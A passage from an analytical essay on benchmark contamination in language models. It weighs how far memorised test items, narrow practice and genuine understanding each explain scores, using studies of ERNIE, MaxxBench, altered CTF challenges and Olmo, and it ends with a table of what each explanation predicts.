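If ERNIE's accuracy on the remaining questions approximates what it would score without memory, memorisation added about 1 point to its score on OpenBookQA, 5 on GSM8K and 9 on GPQA. The Anti-Hack adjustment subtracts 84, 74 and 26 points respectively. Memory therefore seems to have helped most on GPQA, which ERNIE had memorised least, because the questions are hard enough that ERNIE often could not have answered them without remembering the answer. ERNIE's 50.2 per cent on the remaining GPQA questions is also close to the other three models' scores, which range from 47.5 to 50.9.

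No such estimate is possible for HumanEval because ERNIE reproduced all but six of its 164 problems. It solved those six, so its Anti-Hack score was 3.66% (six out of 164), the highest possible after the adjustment.

The estimates in the table depend on the reproduced questions being about as hard as the others. To check this, the researchers could score DeepSeek's model, which reproduced no GPQA questions, on the same two groups. If it also did 26 points better on the questions that ERNIE reproduced, those questions would simply be easier.

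The estimates also assume that ERNIE had not memorised the remaining items. A model may have memorised an item without ever writing it out, or may have memorised its content in different words. The HumanEval+ score also depends heavily on what counts as a match. HumanEval+ uses the same problems as HumanEval with more thorough tests, and its official solutions can differ. ERNIE reproduced 98.8 per cent of the HumanEval+ questions, but only 6.1 per cent with a matching solution. Its Anti-Hack score is therefore 78.66 on HumanEval+, compared with 3.66 on HumanEval. If reproducing the question alone counts as a match, the HumanEval+ score drops to 1.22 and ERNIE's overall average to 60.93.

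The rule can also count items as memorised when a model has not memorised them. WinoGrande consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers. One sentence says that Sarah was a much better surgeon than Maria, so one of them always got the easier cases, and the other has "harder" instead of "easier". A model that sees one sentence can write the other, and all four models "reproduced" between 12.6 and 14.4 per cent of the test set. The paper warns that these matches are not evidence of leakage, but still deducts them in its averages. They account for about a third of the small losses of the DeepSeek and Tencent models.

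### Changing the tasks

Removing remembered items requires the researcher to know which items the model remembers. Changing the tasks avoids this problem, because a remembered answer should fail on the altered version whether or not anyone knows the model remembers it.

DeepSWE is a set of 113 programming tasks in open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, its makers wrote the tasks from scratch and never contributed the solutions to the projects. A model therefore can't have learned the solutions from the projects' public history, as it could with SWE-bench Verified. A developer could still train a model on the tasks after their release. MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published in October 2026, changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 of these tasks and updates the tests to match. One kind of change requires lowercase filenames.

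*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a rerun of the comparison with two models, using four attempts at each original task and two at each altered one. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8 per cent of the original tasks and 62.5 per cent of the altered ones, a drop of 13.3 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro dropped 15.8 points, from 83.8 to 68.0 per cent.

The paper suggests that the models may have overfitted to the original tasks. The drop is consistent with that, but an additional requirement also gives a model one more thing to get wrong. Suppose every altered task adds one requirement to the original, and a model misses that requirement 18 or 19 per cent of the time, however well it does on the rest. This alone would produce both drops. The two scores don't show whether the models failed because they remembered the old task or because the new one was harder.

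The failed attempts would be more informative than the number of failures. If a model's program would pass the original tests but breaks only the changed requirement, the model may be following a remembered version of the task. It may also be following a habit, as a programmer who normally capitalises certain filenames could overlook an instruction to write them differently. Memory is a better explanation if the model reproduces an arbitrary detail of the original that the altered task no longer mentions. Failures unrelated to the change suggest the altered task is harder in general.

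Benkraouda and colleagues altered reverse-engineering challenges in ways meant to keep the difficulty constant. They renamed each challenge or paraphrased its description, but did not change the program that the model had to analyse. They tested each model only on altered versions of challenges it had solved in their original form.

| Model | picoCTF, renamed | picoCTF, paraphrased | NYU-CTF, renamed | NYU-CTF, paraphrased |
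|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 96% | 100% | 92% | 92% |
| Codex | 95% | 95% | 81% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 95% | 70% | 75% |

Memory does not explain this pattern well. The models had recalled parts of flags from picoCTF and almost nothing from NYU-CTF, so changing the names should have hurt them more on picoCTF, but it hurt them more on NYU-CTF.

Ordinary variation between attempts is a more likely explanation for the drops. The researchers tested each model only on challenges it had already solved, so every model started at 100 per cent and any change had to be a fall. A model with a 70 per cent chance of solving a challenge will fail about three reruns in ten even if the challenge is unchanged. GPT-5 had solved 89 per cent of picoCTF but only 39 per cent of NYU-CTF, so many of its NYU-CTF successes may have been on challenges it solves only some of the time. The samples are also small.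 Codex had solved about 16 of the NYU-CTF challenges, so its drops amount to three failures after renaming and two after paraphrasing.

Benkraouda and colleagues did not run the unaltered challenges a second time as a control, and they acknowledge that making only one attempt per setting is a limitation. Their comparison of four prompting strategies gives a rough idea of how much results vary when the challenge stays the same. Only 72 per cent of the cases solved by at least one strategy were solved by all four.

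The small drops on picoCTF do not rule out memory either. Renaming a challenge leaves its flag unchanged, so a model that recognises the program can still submit a remembered flag. A stronger test would put a new flag inside the program, so that the required analysis stays the same but the old flag is wrong.

### Memory, practice and difficulty

Testing a model that cannot have trained on the original tasks shows how much harder an alteration makes them. For MaxxBench, this could be a model whose training ended before DeepSWE came out. If it also lost 13 points on the altered tasks, difficulty would be enough to explain DeepSeek's drop. But an older model is usually weaker, and the same change may lower a weak model's score by more or less than a strong model's. Experienced programmers who had seen neither version could also serve as a comparison, with some attempting the original tasks and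 others the altered ones.

Alternatively, the researcher can write new tasks in the same style and make the same alteration to half of them. The model has no memory of these tasks, so the difference between its scores on the two halves measures the effect of the alteration alone. If the alteration lowers the model's score by 3 points on the new tasks but by 13 on the published ones, the additional 10 points need another explanation, such as memory of the published tasks.

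The new tasks also help identify narrow practice, which is training on many similar exercises but not the test items themselves. A model trained this way should do well on new tasks in the same format, while a model that relies on remembered items should not. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on copies of half of a benchmark, which provides separate estimates of the effects of practice and memory. The gain on the unseen half comes from practice, and any additional gain on the copied half comes from memory of specific items.

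| Benchmark | Gain on copied items | Gain on unseen items | Additional gain on copied items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | about 20 points | about 20 points | about 0 |
| ZebraLogic | 11.5 points | 6.5 points | 5 points |
| MBPP | 17 points | 9 points | 8 points |

In all three cases, practice accounts for at least half of the gain, so the score would still be inflated if every copied item were removed from the test. Part of the improvement may be real learning, because the training examples included worked solutions by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. However, the gains mostly did not carry over to related benchmarks.

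*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* reports a similar result for programming. Models optimised for SWE-bench improved little or not at all on the paper's other coding tasks or on LiveCodeBench, another coding benchmark. To distinguish the effect of practice from a general skill, a researcher therefore needs at least one test of the same skill in a different format that is easy enough for any improvement to show.

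### Do memory and understanding exclude each other?

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes the score on leaked items as reflecting "recall rather than capability", as if a model had to rely on one or the other. Benkraouda and colleagues conclude that genuine analysis coexists with memorisation. They disagree partly because whether a model used its memory to answer an item is a different question from whether it could have answered without it. Someone who knows by heart that seven times eight is 56 can usually also work it out. If they can, recalling the answer in an arithmetic test does not make their score overstate their ability.

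The fourth statement in the chain, that the score is inflated, depends only on whether the model could have answered the questions without remembering them. ERNIE probably could have for most of OpenBookQA, since it was almost as accurate on the questions it did not reproduce as on those it did.

Knowing whether the model used its memory helps predict what it will do when a task changes. Kimi K3.1 Pro may well have been able to follow the edited instruction in Terminal-Bench, but its memory of the hidden rule interfered. A model that both remembers and understands a task therefore won't necessarily rely on the right one of the two.

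Some benchmark items test little besides memory. Nwadike and colleagues discuss an MMLU question that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. The answer is "appeal to ignorance", a name nobody could work out from the question, so the item tests whether the model remembers the term. A researcher can still find out whether the model learned the term or only the answer to this question by giving it a new argument that commits the fallacy and asking for the name.

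A specialist in operations research who has read the papers behind FrontierOR is better at the job, because the algorithms are useful for other problems. If Fable 5 did gain something from remembering these algorithms, a user with a similar problem would benefit too. Remembering the official solution to a HumanEval problem is much less useful outside HumanEval. A score that benefits from memory is less misleading if the memory also helps with the work the benchmark is supposed to represent.

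Nwadike and colleagues require stronger evidence of reasoning than success on slightly altered items. They argue that evaluators cannot tell from correct answers alone whether a model searched through intermediate steps or completed a practised pattern. Evaluators should therefore check whether the steps are valid and whether they faithfully represent how the model reached its answer.

Written steps are useful evidence of reasoning, but a model can memorise steps as well as answers. When ERNIE wrote out GSM8K questions, it included their worked solutions. If a model answered the original question with one of those solutions, an evaluator would see valid steps leading to the right answer and could mistake recitation for reasoning. The steps are stronger evidence when they answer an altered question, particularly one that needs more steps than the original.

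An agent's actions are harder to reproduce from memory than an explanation. Vetto notes that four leading agents spent 23 to 34 per cent of their actions on ProgramBench running the original program to see how it behaved. An agent that could write the source code from memory would have less reason to do this, though it might still do so to check its work. In the reverse-engineering study, successful agents examined the program's disassembled or decompiled code in 6 per cent of their picoCTF runs, compared with 64 per cent on NYU-CTF. The agents may have remembered solutions to picoCTF, but Benkraouda and colleagues describe its challenges as mostly easy and based on source code, so the agents often had no need to disassemble or decompile the program.

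A critic could argue that practised pattern completion is a kind of understanding if it works on every variation anyone tries. This is correct under a definition based on altered items, and the remaining disagreement is about how far the variations should go. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) goes further than most. It compares six coding agents on three mainstream benchmarks and on problems in obscure programming languages such as Brainfuck and Befunge-98. The agents' scores were close together on the mainstream benchmarks and much further apart in the obscure languages. Familiarity may hide differences in how well agents adapt, although scores also bunch together when a test is too easy. A low score in Brainfuck would show that an agent's skill depends on a familiar language, not that it fails to understand Python.

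The table lists what each explanation of a high score predicts. "High" and "low" are relative to a model that has not seen the benchmark, so that we don't mistake a change in difficulty for a failure of understanding.

| What produces the score | Item-recall test | Altered items | New items in the same format | Same skill in another format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of the items | Succeeds | Low, often with the original answer | Low | Low |
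| Practice on the format | Fails | High if the changes are small | High | Low |
| Understanding without memory | Fails | High | High | High |
| Understanding and memory | Succeeds | High | High | High |

The last two rows differ only in the item-recall test, so a successful recall test does not show that a score is inflated. Researchers have to judge that from the columns on altered and new items. A model may also fit different rows for different items. ERNIE probably did on GPQA, where it seems to have been able to solve about half of the memorised questions without relying on memory. Researchers can estimate that share if they keep the results for each item, but not from a single average for the whole benchmark.
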